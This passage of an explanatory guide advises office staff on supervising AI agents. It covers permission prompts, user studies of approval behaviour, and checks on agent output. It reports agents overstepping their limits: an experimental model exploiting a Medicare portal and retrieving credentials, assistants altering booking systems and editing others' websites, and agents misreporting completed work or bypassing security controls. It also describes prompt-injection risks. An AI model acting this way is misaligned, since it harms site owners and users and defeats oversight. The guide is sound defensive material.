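| Saved pages, no logins, no connectors and no web access | The agent writes false notes |

Suppose a leak of the full customer records would cost the wholesaler £200,000 and a set of false notes would cost £500. If every successful injection caused the full loss, the average cost per job would be about £18,300 with the records exposed and £46 with only the notes exposed. The sums are invented, but the ratio between them is why the setup is worth an hour's work.

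An outbound channel is any route by which the agent can send data out, including the web. Limiting the agent to the 240 approved websites only partly helps, because the hostile page is on one of those sites, and the site's owner or an attacker may be able to read what the agent sends there. Removing web access while the agent reads closes that route. If this is impractical, the analyst can at least remove the label "at risk" from the list, so that a leak reveals only business names and public addresses.

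### When the agent oversteps on someone else's website

A separate browser profile protects the analyst's own accounts but does little to protect the websites she visits. Even with no logins and no attacker involved, an agent can overreach by ignoring a site's limits, probing for hidden pages or submitting a form.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), a government agency responsible for cyber security, describes an Australian gym member who had an AI assistant book classes. Without approval, the assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. ASD calls this behaviour specification gaming, meaning that the agent technically achieves the goal but in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted. ASD advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive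 tasks and to avoid giving them broad access.

AI agents have also affected small websites. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents apparently built by OpenAI took unauthorised actions such as posting messages. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the sites included a teacher's chemistry website, where agents edited comments to leave data for other agents. The owners of such sites, like many of the wholesaler's customers, may have nobody monitoring for this activity.

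#### The Medicare portal, June 2026

In the best-documented case, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model. One of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, which did not require access to a restricted system. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces the company's explanation that its models were supposed to answer such questions from published statistics.

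Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance programme. OpenAI later told the government agency running the portal that the model had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting interface. The model needed no account or password to do this. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

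OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records. In its 10 September email, it also said there was no evidence of access to credentials, but in its public statement at the end of the month, it listed credentials among the items the model retrieved.

The same statement describes activity on three other Australian sites:

| Organisation | What the agents did |
|---|---|
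| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Used a public crime map's interface and received system settings and logs |
| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key to retrieve settings and aggregate survey statistics |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Retrieved apparently public statistics, and failed in separate attempts to bypass access controls |

These cases show that it can be hard to tell which parts of a website are public. The crime map supplies credentials to any visitor's browser so that the map can load its data. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the Victorian health data should have been accessible. A scraping agent that looks for the data behind a chart may use a technique that is acceptable on one site but not on the next. The analyst should limit the agent to pages that a visitor can open by following ordinary links, and have it ask before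 it uses any key it finds.

The case is weak evidence of how often commercial products behave this way, because the model was for internal use only and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian inquiry that the breaches were accidental and "not super sophisticated" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). This is only partly reassuring, because many agents could find a simple weakness.

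The breach also went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, but did not notify the agency until September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach. An analyst who received a plausible spending figure from such an agent would have had no reason to suspect how the agent obtained it. Keeping the script and a list of every address it requested would at least let a colleague in IT check.

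### Legal exposure

The law on agents that exceed their authorisation is unsettled. OpenAI accepts in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed government websites in ways "they were not authorised to". ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Australia set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether a criminal offence had occurred. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, citing the broadcaster ABC, reports that government sources thought a breach of the law unlikely at that early stage.

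For a British wholesaler, the main questions fall under existing law:

- Unauthorised access. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by using a computer to seek access to data that they know they are not authorised to have. An analyst who did not know what her agent was doing may have a defence, but it becomes much weaker if she reads about a bypassed login in the agent's report and runs the job again.
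- Disruption. Section 3 of the same Act covers unauthorised acts that a person carries out with intent to impair a computer's operation, or recklessly. This is a further reason to keep the request rate low.
- Personal data. The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) applies to personal data even when it is already public. Many small customers are sole traders, so a note about the business may also be a note about a person. The company needs a lawful basis for collecting it and may have to tell the people concerned.
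- Copying. Copyright and database rights can restrict copying, and a website's terms of use may prohibit automated collection. Short factual notes in the agent's own words carry less risk than a stored copy of every page.

Before the first run, the analyst can take these questions to the company's legal or data protection team, along with the list of sites, the details she wants to collect and the date she will delete the saved pages.

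## Approving an agent's actions while it works

Many agents pause before certain actions and ask the user to allow or deny them. These permission prompts let the analyst at the wholesaler stop a mistake before it reaches the database or leaves the company, but only if she can tell which requests to refuse. A review after the work is done may come too late.

### Three permission designs

Most products use one of three designs, or a mixture:

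- Approve every action. The agent stops each time and waits for the user's answer.
- Model review. A model examines each proposed action, lets some through and refers the rest to the user.
- Rules set in advance. The user decides that the agent may always take a certain kind of action, must ask first, or may never take it. Administrators can also set rules for all staff.

Approving every action gives the user the most control but takes the most time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who worked this way took about eight seconds per decision. If the analyst's agent asked before opening each of the 1,920 web pages, she would spend more than four hours answering prompts.

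Having a model review the agent's actions saves much of that time, but the user usually can't see how the model decides, and the model can approve a harmful action.

Rules take little time once they exist, but the software has to work out which rule covers each action. Yan's program uses a model to do this from each tool's name and description. In a test that included many difficult cases, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. The program also labels each tool as a whole, so a tool that runs SQL gets the same labels whether the agent is reading one row or deleting a table.

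#### What commercial products did in mid-2026

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in late May and early June. Most relied on frequent permission prompts. The usual alternative was to have a model review the agent's actions, but users could barely see or control that review.

| Product | Finding |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked about every action that had a permission setting, with no way to approve any in advance |
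| ChatGPT, agent mode | Had no permission settings for its remote browser, where it could open Gmail without asking |
| Claude | Sometimes approved an action itself under the setting "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Kept folder access in old sessions, with no way to withdraw it in the app |
| Codex | Left model review off by default, but applied it to every tool in the session once the user turned it on |

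These products change often, so some of the findings may be out of date. The Claude result is the most worrying for a non-specialist, because someone who selects "Needs approval" will expect a prompt. In the case Michael and Roesner recorded, Claude only created an email draft, which does little harm. But the user could not turn this behaviour off without blocking the tool.

### What the user needs to know to answer a prompt

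A good answer depends on four things:

1. The action. What will the agent do, and to which file, record or person?
2. The consequence. Who will see the result, and what will it change or cost?
3. The need. Does the task require this action?
4. Reversibility. Can someone undo it, and how?

Suppose the analyst has asked the agent to save the finished workbook in the sales team's folder. The agent then displays this prompt:

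```text
Allow files.create_link?
path:    /Sales/at_risk_customers.xlsx
scope:   anonymous
role:    editor
expires: null

[Allow]   [Always allow]   [Deny]
```

She might think "anonymous" means that the file hides the customers' names. It actually means that people can open the file without identifying themselves. A plain-language version would avoid this misunderstanding:

> If you approve, the agent will create a link to the list of 240 at-risk customers. Anyone with the link can read and change the list without logging in, and the link will never expire. You asked the agent only to save the list in the sales team's folder, which the team can already open. You can turn off the link later, but that won't remove copies people have downloaded.

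With this version, she has good reason to choose Deny.

Software can produce most of this text from the link's settings. The sentence about what she asked for requires a judgement about the task, which a model would have to make and could get wrong. Letting the agent write the whole description is also risky. In the Excel demonstration described earlier, Claude's prompt mentioned only a visualisation, although the change included a formula that leaked data. The prompt should therefore keep the exact command available so the analyst can send it to a colleague in IT.

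More technical detail might not help a non-specialist. In *Claude Coworks*, the blogger thezvi passes on a complaint that Claude Cowork showed users code and technical notes that could confuse people without a technical background.

The "Always allow" button needs particular care because it can make one approval apply to later actions. If an analyst clicks it to share a harmless price list, the agent might later share the customer list without asking.

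### An experiment with people outside the software industry

Yan's experiment is the closest available test of how non-specialists use the three designs. It took place in August 2026 with 113 US residents, none of whom worked in the software industry.

#### How the experiment worked

Each participant supervised a scripted AI assistant through the same simulated day. The assistant sorted email, arranged a trip to the airport and finished some travel plans. It proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

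The participants used one of three designs:

- 34 people approved or denied every action.
- 44 people had model review. The model let eight actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions.
- 35 people first wrote four rules, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each, they chose to allow the action automatically, ask first or never allow it. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

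All the prompts described the actions in plain language, for example "Read your recent bank transactions".

#### What the participants blocked

| | Approve every action | Model review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

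After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8.1 to 32.1 points, so the size of the gap is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear. The adjusted gap between rules and model review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

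The participants who saw every action were selective, approving 94% of the required actions but only about 40% of those that overreached.

In the model review group, the reviewing model referred every overreach action to the user, so a person had approved all the overreach that went ahead. A real reviewing model would sometimes miss an overreach action, so 53.9% may be too optimistic for this design.

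#### Why the rules gave less protection

The participants set 114 of their 140 rules (81.4%) to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Most decisions therefore came back to them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw in those prompts. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 and 15 ran automatically.

No required action involved private information, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked both of its overreach actions without affecting the task. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Participants did not know in advance what the assistant would need, so they may have thought it sensible to keep the decision open.

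It is less clear why people with rules approved more overreach at the prompts than the other groups did. Part of the reason may be that the strictest people had chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts. This can't explain the lower overall protection, because the 39.6% already includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test this.

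Participants reported feeling highly in control in all three designs, with no reliable difference between them. An employer therefore can't judge how well a permission system works by asking staff whether they feel in control.

#### The phone call

When the assistant asked to call the airport to confirm a flight, almost everyone agreed, although nobody had requested the call. The table shows the share of prompts that participants approved. The last column includes only people whose rules produced a prompt for that action.

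| Overreach action | Approve every action | Model review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

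Without the call, the share of overreach blocked rises to about 68% when people approved every action, 60% with model review and 45% with rules. The call therefore lowers the share blocked for all three designs but does not cause the gap between them.

Yan counts an action as overreach if the assigned task did not require it, but approving such an action is not always a mistake. A traveller may welcome the suggestion of insurance and decide to buy it. The 40% approval rate therefore doesn't measure how often users approved actions by mistake.

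People also seem to have abandoned some limits they had set for themselves. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle similar situations. In the rules group, 56 of the later overreach prompts concerned something the participant had said the assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of them. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds.

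#### How far the results apply to office work

Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone. Among the 94 participants assigned at random, those with rules still blocked 25 points less overreach than those who approved every action. The later recruits therefore do not explain the result, although only 16 of the 94 used rules.

Participants also had nothing real at stake. People might take more care with their own bank account, or less care on a busy afternoon at work. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, probably far more than an employee would normally see, which may have kept participants alert. The session took about 11 minutes, too short to show how people behave after weeks of prompts.

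The prompts were also easier to understand than many that the analyst would see. One read "Read your private messages", yet about a third of people who reviewed every action still approved it. Plain language is necessary, but it alone doesn't ensure that people refuse an action they did not ask for.

The experiment had no comparison group of experts, so it does not show that technical training would have helped. A brief search found no study in which specialists and non-specialists judged the same agent actions. An expert is more likely to understand `scope: anonymous` but may be no better at refusing an unnecessary action that is easy to understand.

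### Rules for the customer-list job

The analyst can avoid the main weakness in the experiment by choosing "ask" only where her answer would really depend on the case:

| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the 1,920 saved pages | Allow | The pages are similar and the session contains no customer records |
| Send emails or chat messages | Never | No stage of the job needs it |
| Change or delete database records | Never | She asked only for a list |
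| Create a sharing link | Ask | The answer depends on the file and who will receive it |

For the two "never" rows, disconnecting email and using a read-only database account give stronger protection, because neither depends on the software matching the action to the right rule.

Yan suggests that products could also offer narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one colleague but asking before messaging anyone new. Such rules would suit office work better than a single rule for all messages, but the experiment did not test them.

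### How software practitioners answer prompts

Professionals also find prompts difficult to manage. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could report more than one habit:

| Reported behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
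| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Take more care over writing, deleting or extra privileges | 76.6% |
| Take more care when a request is unexpected | 63.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

The practitioners considered much the same things as a careful non-specialist would. They were more willing to approve an action if it fitted the task, affected a limited area or took place in an isolated environment. Several interviewees also considered whether they could undo the action. One was cautious about deletions and relied on backups to recover from mistakes.

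In the survey, 61.7% also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% said the same of email or other personal information. These answers describe what people expect to do, but Yan's participants often approved actions they had earlier ruled out. The analyst could not strictly keep sensitive data from an agent anyway, because her job is about customer records.

#### Approval fatigue

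Approval fatigue means becoming less careful after answering many approval requests. One interviewee said checking and approving each request was exhausting. Another stopped paying attention because the requests were so similar. A third, who had three hours to deliver some work, planned to read nothing and only test the result.

Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of permission prompts. This figure alone does not prove that users are careless. If one prompt in 100 concerned overreach and users decided as Yan's every-action group did, they would approve about 94% of all prompts, because nearly all of them would concern necessary work. The danger is that a user who has just approved 50 harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it.

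Some researchers want software to learn from a user's earlier answers and make later decisions automatically. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicted people's data-sharing decisions with 85.1% accuracy, using a study of 205 participants. Such a model could greatly reduce the number of approval prompts. However, the participants often granted too much or too little access, and a model that predicts their answers well would repeat those mistakes. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than what the user wants.

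#### Problems that a correct answer does not solve

If the analyst refuses one action, the agent may pursue the same aim another way. One interviewee denied several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on working. He could not tell whether its new method respected the limits he had tried to set. When the analyst denies a request, she should therefore state the wider limit, for example "do not share this file with anyone outside the sales team by any method".

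An approval can also cover more than the user intended. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. Its access allowed this, but the user had not asked for it. Limiting the agent to one folder of copies would have prevented this.

The study relies on what volunteers said about themselves, and nobody checked whether their decisions were right. Their self-assessments may be unreliable, since 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood what their agents did, yet 62.6% doubted whether agents did what they claimed. The survey also can't show whether senior practitioners make better decisions than junior ones, because it had no question about seniority.

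### Watching a web agent on manipulative pages

Some products let the user watch the agent and step in at any time. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of oversight with 22 people and 16 tasks on imitation shopping, social media and video sites. Each site contained a dark pattern, a design that manipulates visitors, such as a data-sharing box that is already ticked.

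Each participant did eight tasks alone. For the other eight, they watched recordings of OpenAI's web agent Operator and could pause the video or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent did.

People who oversaw the agent avoided the manipulation more often on ten tasks, equally often on four and less often on two. The average avoidance rate across the tasks rose from 72% to 85%. The paper reports an improvement on 14 tasks, but its results show that the rate was already 100% on four of these. Only about 11 people did each task under each condition, so the figures for single tasks are uncertain.

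The agent itself may account for much of the improvement. In an earlier phase without human oversight, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Participants who oversaw it did worst on those five, avoiding each one between 25% and 82% of the time, compared with at least 91% for each of the others. As in Yan's experiment, protection was weakest where it depended most on a person's decision.

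Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention. Several participants looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent had chosen. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when they watched the agent, compared with 59% when they worked alone. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its actions, and eight participants described switching between the two. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

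Even so, people could stop a bad outcome without recognising the manipulation. They often ended a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. The analyst can do the same if she has decided beforehand what the agent should be doing.

The recordings showed an agent from 2025, and participants could not redirect it as they could in real use. The pages contained manipulative designs but no prompt injection, which can be much harder to see.

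### Can ordinary users watch for suspicious actions?

Vendors still ask users to provide some of this protection. Anthropic's *Use Cowork safely* tells people to monitor Claude for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Anthropic's help pages already had a similar tip when the company released Claude Cowork in January 2026. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) said at the time that Anthropic placed much of the responsibility for secure use on users.

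In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, Willison (2026) objected that it was unfair to ask "regular non-programmer users" to detect attacks when they don't know what an attack looks like. He assumed that Anthropic also had strong protections, and he considered the company honest for warning that attacks remained possible.

He made the same point on the forum Hacker News, in the thread *Cowork* (2026). Replying for Anthropic, felixrieseberg pointed out that Cowork runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's own, which can access only the folders the user selects. He also accepted that there was much more to do.

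The reply partly answers the objection, because limiting which folders the agent can access works even if the user notices nothing. It does not explain how the user would recognise an attack on the files inside those folders, such as the one PromptArmor demonstrated.

The limit also matters less when Claude controls the user's screen directly. Anthropic warns that this feature works without the permission checks that apply to Cowork's other tools, so it is more important for the user to watch what Claude does. The company strongly advises against using Claude in a browser with sensitive information. Anthropic's *Using Cowork* also recommends caution on sites where the user has signed in.

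These warnings are easier to follow than the instruction to look for suspicious actions. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* likewise tells the university's users to keep passwords, financial records and personal data out of any folder that Claude can access. The analyst can do this before she starts and check it without technical knowledge.

The evidence mostly supports Willison's view. People in both experiments let through actions they could plainly see, and the effects of a prompt injection may be far less visible. But neither experiment tested whether non-specialists can detect prompt injection, so how often they would notice it is unknown.

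A vendor or employer could make the advice more useful by replacing "suspicious actions" with events that the analyst can recognise. She should stop the session and call IT if the agent:

- opens a website or file that has nothing to do with her request;
- asks for a password or login code;
- tries to send, share or upload something she did not ask it to send;
- says that a web page or document has told it to do something;
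- continues with an action she has already refused.

Staff should not ask the agent whether an action is safe, because an agent that has mistaken an attacker's text for their instructions may say yes.

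## Checking the finished work for errors and unsafe actions

When the agent reports that the job is finished, the analyst has to check both whether the result is right and whether the agent did anything it should not have done. The APEX-Harm tests showed that passing one check is little evidence of passing the other.

| | Is the answer right? | Did the agent act safely? |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | The finished workbook | Other files, messages, sharing links and connections |
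| What to compare it with | The accounts and known customers | What the analyst asked for and allowed |
| Who can judge it | Someone who knows the business | Often someone who knows the systems |

Domain knowledge helps the analyst find errors because a wrong answer often conflicts with something she already knows. If the list includes a hotel that placed a large order last week, she will notice. Her knowledge helps much less with finding unsafe actions, because an open sharing link or a forwarded email changes nothing in the list. She knows which actions the task required, so she can recognise an unnecessary email once she finds it, but it is hard to know where to look.

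### Five checks that need no code

The first four checks test the answer and the fifth tests the agent's actions. The analyst should write down what she expects before she opens the workbook, because it is easy to think of a reason for a surprising figure after seeing it.

#### 1. Compare a total with a trusted figure

The finance team has an official total for last year's sales, but not for "customers likely to leave". The analyst can ask the agent to use the same query to add up last year's sales to all 4,800 customers, then compare the result with the accounts, a check accountants call reconciliation.

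Suppose the accounts show £38.4 million:

| Agent's total | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| £61.7 million | The query counts some orders more than once, as in the earlier example with support tickets |
| £46.1 million | The figure is 20% too high, so it may include VAT |
| £30.2 million | The query leaves out a region, a month or a group of customers |
| £38.3 million | Probably returns or timing, but finance should confirm it |

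The trusted figure must come from outside the agent's work. If the agent supplies both numbers, the same mistake may affect both.

A matching total does not prove that the list is right. Two errors can cancel out, though she is less likely to miss them if she also compares the total for each region. The agent could also get the year's sales right but compare the wrong months when it ranks the customers.

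#### 2. Count the rows

The list should have 240 rows and 240 different customer numbers. The analyst can count the different numbers by copying the column into a blank sheet and using Excel's Remove Duplicates button, which reports how many unique values remain.

She should also account for the customers who are not on the list. If the agent says it excluded 190 closed accounts and 60 customers in dispute and judged 4,310 to be safe, these and the 240 on the list add up to all 4,800 customers. If the groups add up to only 4,655, the query has missed 145 customers.

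#### 3. Test cases with known answers

The analyst can check the list against three or four customers whose correct result she already knows. One has told its sales representative that it is leaving, so it should be on the list. Another buys only at Christmas and should not be. A third opened its account two months ago and has no orders from last year, so its result shows how the agent handles missing data.

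Unusual customers' records are better test cases than typical ones, because a faulty query may still handle ordinary cases correctly. The website notes need a similar check against the original pages. *HANSEL* (2026), a study of how people check web agents' answers, used mistakes such as searching in Highland Park instead of Detroit. Someone has to open the source to notice this kind of mistake, because the answer itself looks normal.

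#### 4. Inspect the extremes

Sorting each column brings its largest, smallest and blank values to the top or bottom. The analyst might find a negative order value, a date in 2062 or a customer whose sales appear to have fallen by 100% because its account number changed.

She should also ask for the ten customers just above and below the cut-off, because a small ranking mistake is most likely to change the result there and the customers just below it do not appear in the finished workbook.

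#### 5. List the files changed and the data sent

Before checking the work, the analyst writes down what the job should have changed. Here, it should have added one new workbook, sent no emails and created no sharing links. Any other change needs an explanation.

| Where to look | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shared folder, sorted by date modified | New and changed files | Deleted files |
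| Version history | Earlier contents of a changed file | Files stored outside the cloud |
| Sent and deleted mail, and forwarding rules | Messages the agent sent or redirected | Data sent by another route |
| The file's sharing settings | New links and new people with access | Links that someone has since removed |
| The agent's activity record | Commands, web addresses and connectors | What a script did after the agent started it |

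This check takes the longest and is the hardest for a non-specialist. The activity record may contain hundreds of technical entries, and data can leak through a web address even if the Sent folder is empty. The analyst can make IT's job much easier by noting when the session started and ended, so that IT can search the company's own logs for those times.

She should not use the agent's final message as the list. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose agent reported updating 15 files when it had left one unchanged.

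### The limits of a spot check

Many people would check this workbook by picking 20 of the 240 rows and comparing them with the ordering system. Suppose that five rows are wrong. The chance that a random 20 misses all five is:

```text
(220/240) × (219/239) × (218/238) × (217/237) × (216/236) ≈ 0.64
```

The first fraction is the chance that the first wrong row is among the 220 the analyst does not check. Each later fraction is the chance that the next wrong row is also among them. She would therefore find none of the wrong rows about 64% of the time.

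| Wrong rows | Chance of missing all, checking 20 | Checking 60 | Checking 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 64% | 23% | 3% |
| 24 | 11% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A small spot check will probably find a mistake that affects many rows, but it can easily miss a few isolated ones. She would have to check 108 rows to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of five wrong rows.

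The table also assumes that she recognises every wrong row she looks at. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted. If the analyst caught the same share, the chance of finding none of the five errors in a check of 20 rows would rise from 64% to 83%. Reviewing video ratings takes more judgement than comparing two order totals, so she should catch a larger share.

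Checking a sample of the 240 rows can't reveal a customer the agent left out, so the analyst needs names from another source. She could ask three sales representatives which customers they are worried about, then check whether those customers are on the list.

### How well people find errors

Researchers documented frequent spreadsheet errors long before AI agents existed. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) lists four experiments by Raymond Panko and his co-authors in which 24% to 86% of the spreadsheets contained at least one error. The share of cells with errors was much lower, between 1.1% and 5.6%, but even a low rate makes an error likely across many cells. If each of 100 cells has an independent 1.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 67%.

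Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, argues from research on human error that people are unaware of most of their mistakes and overestimate their ability to find them. According to *Exploring Human Factors in Spreadsheet Development* (2008), people's accuracy improved only slightly when Panko showed them evidence that all spreadsheet developers were overconfident. Employers should therefore expect little from telling staff to "check the output carefully" unless they also give them specific checks.

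#### Analysts checking AI work

*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) found that some analysts focused on the procedure, asking what the AI had done, while others focused on the data, asking whether the results made sense. Analysts often moved between the two approaches, for example by noticing a problem in the code and then confirming it in the results.

Someone who cannot read code has to rely mainly on the second approach. She can ask the agent to explain its procedure in plain language, but she cannot easily confirm that the explanation matches the code.

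Recent studies suggest that even people with expertise in the subject have this difficulty. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) observed scientists working with an agent on data from their own field. The scientists used what they already knew to judge its work, but the study recorded 32 occasions, across eight participants, when a scientist could not tell what the agent had done, which default settings it had used or what state the analysis was in.

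In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people worked with an agent on three computer tasks. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical problems, the person and agent together got the first task wrong in one of nine attempts, the second in five of ten and the third in ten of twelve. Many participants reviewed only the final result, or investigated only when something in it looked unlikely, which catches obvious mistakes but not plausible ones.

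People want to check the work AI does for them. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) surveyed its 16 study participants, all of whom had used Excel before. It found that 69% said they double-checked AI calculations by hand, and 75% worried about missing errors they would have caught if they had done the work themselves.

Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compared conversations in which Claude produced a finished item, such as a document or program, with those in which it did not. When Claude produced one, users gave more detailed instructions but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. The Decoder reports that the analysis covered nearly 10,000 conversations from January. In *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic notes that these are correlations. A polished result may discourage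 checking, but people may also test a document or program after the conversation ends, which Anthropic cannot see.

People can also notice a problem without correcting it. The experts in *EduPanel* gave the planted errors clearly lower marks than the correct output, yet they revised their own ratings only 21% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 17% when it was right. The analyst should decide in advance what to do if a check fails. For example, if the totals do not reconcile, she does not send the list.

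### What studies of developers add

#### Confidence and insecure code

*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known experiment on confidence in AI-assisted code, by Perry and colleagues (2023). Developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant was much weaker than today's agents, so the finding about code quality may no longer hold. The mismatch between confidence and security may last longer, because a program can work perfectly and still have a security flaw.

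Bappy and colleagues then interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and observed 14 of them complete coding tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks contained security problems that the instructions did not mention.

Only two of the 14 found such a problem. One read the code for updating a user's profile and saw that it trusted the user number in the request, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and its answer covered attacks he had not considered. The two had different levels of experience, and experience did not reliably predict who would find a problem.

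According to the paper, none of the participants mentioned security in their first request, although another passage says that 12 of the 14 left it out. Most or all of them therefore omitted it minutes after discussing security in an interview. The study is small and the model is old, but it suggests that people who know about security don't always ask for it.

A non-specialist could repeat only the second engineer's method, because it took one plain-language question, though she may need help with the answer.

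#### SWE-chat

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of real sessions between developers and coding agents. The dataset was first released in April 2026, but the figures here come from the September version, which contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects.

Claude Code, the source of most sessions, stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or objected to its work in about 50%. Baumann and colleagues conclude that agents rarely signal uncertainty and that errors are typically found only when users inspect the output. The claim about how errors are found is an interpretation of the sessions, because they do not count how users found them.

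The researchers also ran an automatic security scanner on the code before and after each saved change:

| Who wrote the code | Detected vulnerabilities introduced per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| Human only | 0.12 |
| Human and agent together | 0.15 |
| Agent wrote over 99% (vibe coding) | 0.47 |

The vibe-coding rate is about 3.8 times the human-only rate, but the agent may not have caused the difference. People may use vibe coding for different kinds of software or review the code less carefully. A scanner also finds only the patterns it has rules for, and attackers cannot exploit every flaw it reports. One rule, about how projects refer to outside tools in their automated workflows, produced 33% of the findings.

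The people in the dataset are open-source developers who agreed to publish their sessions, so the findings apply unevenly to office staff:

| Finding | Does it carry over to non-specialists? |
|---|---|
| The agent rarely asks for clarification | Probably, if they use the same product, though vague requests might prompt more questions |
| Users must inspect the output to find errors | Yes, and they have fewer ways to do it |
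| Users object to about half of the agent's work | Doubtful, because developers can spot problems that office staff cannot |
| Vibe-coded changes introduce 3.8 times as many detected vulnerabilities | The direction may apply to dashboards and scripts, but the ratio should not be used as an estimate |

The ratio has no clear meaning for a spreadsheet or a database query. It matters more once the analyst turns her workbook into a dashboard, which is software that other people can reach.

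The dataset also leaves out sessions in which the user discarded all of the agent's work, so the real failure rate is probably higher than the rate in the dataset.

### Serious failures may be the hardest to notice

In an October 2026 study, Mittal and colleagues used 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents to list 23 types of "delegation failure", or ways an agent can depart from what its user expected. Examples include reporting work it did not do, acting outside the task, bypassing a security control and exposing information.

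They then showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users. Each person assessed five, so between 14 and 17 people rated each type:

| Failure | People who had experienced it |
|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user despite contrary evidence | 15 of 17 |
| Running on without making progress | 11 of 17 |
| Bypassing a security control | 5 of 17 |
| Exposing information | 1 of 14 |

Participants expected the more serious of the 23 types of failure to be harder to notice (the correlation was −0.61, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). They rated bypassing a security control and exposing information as the most serious.

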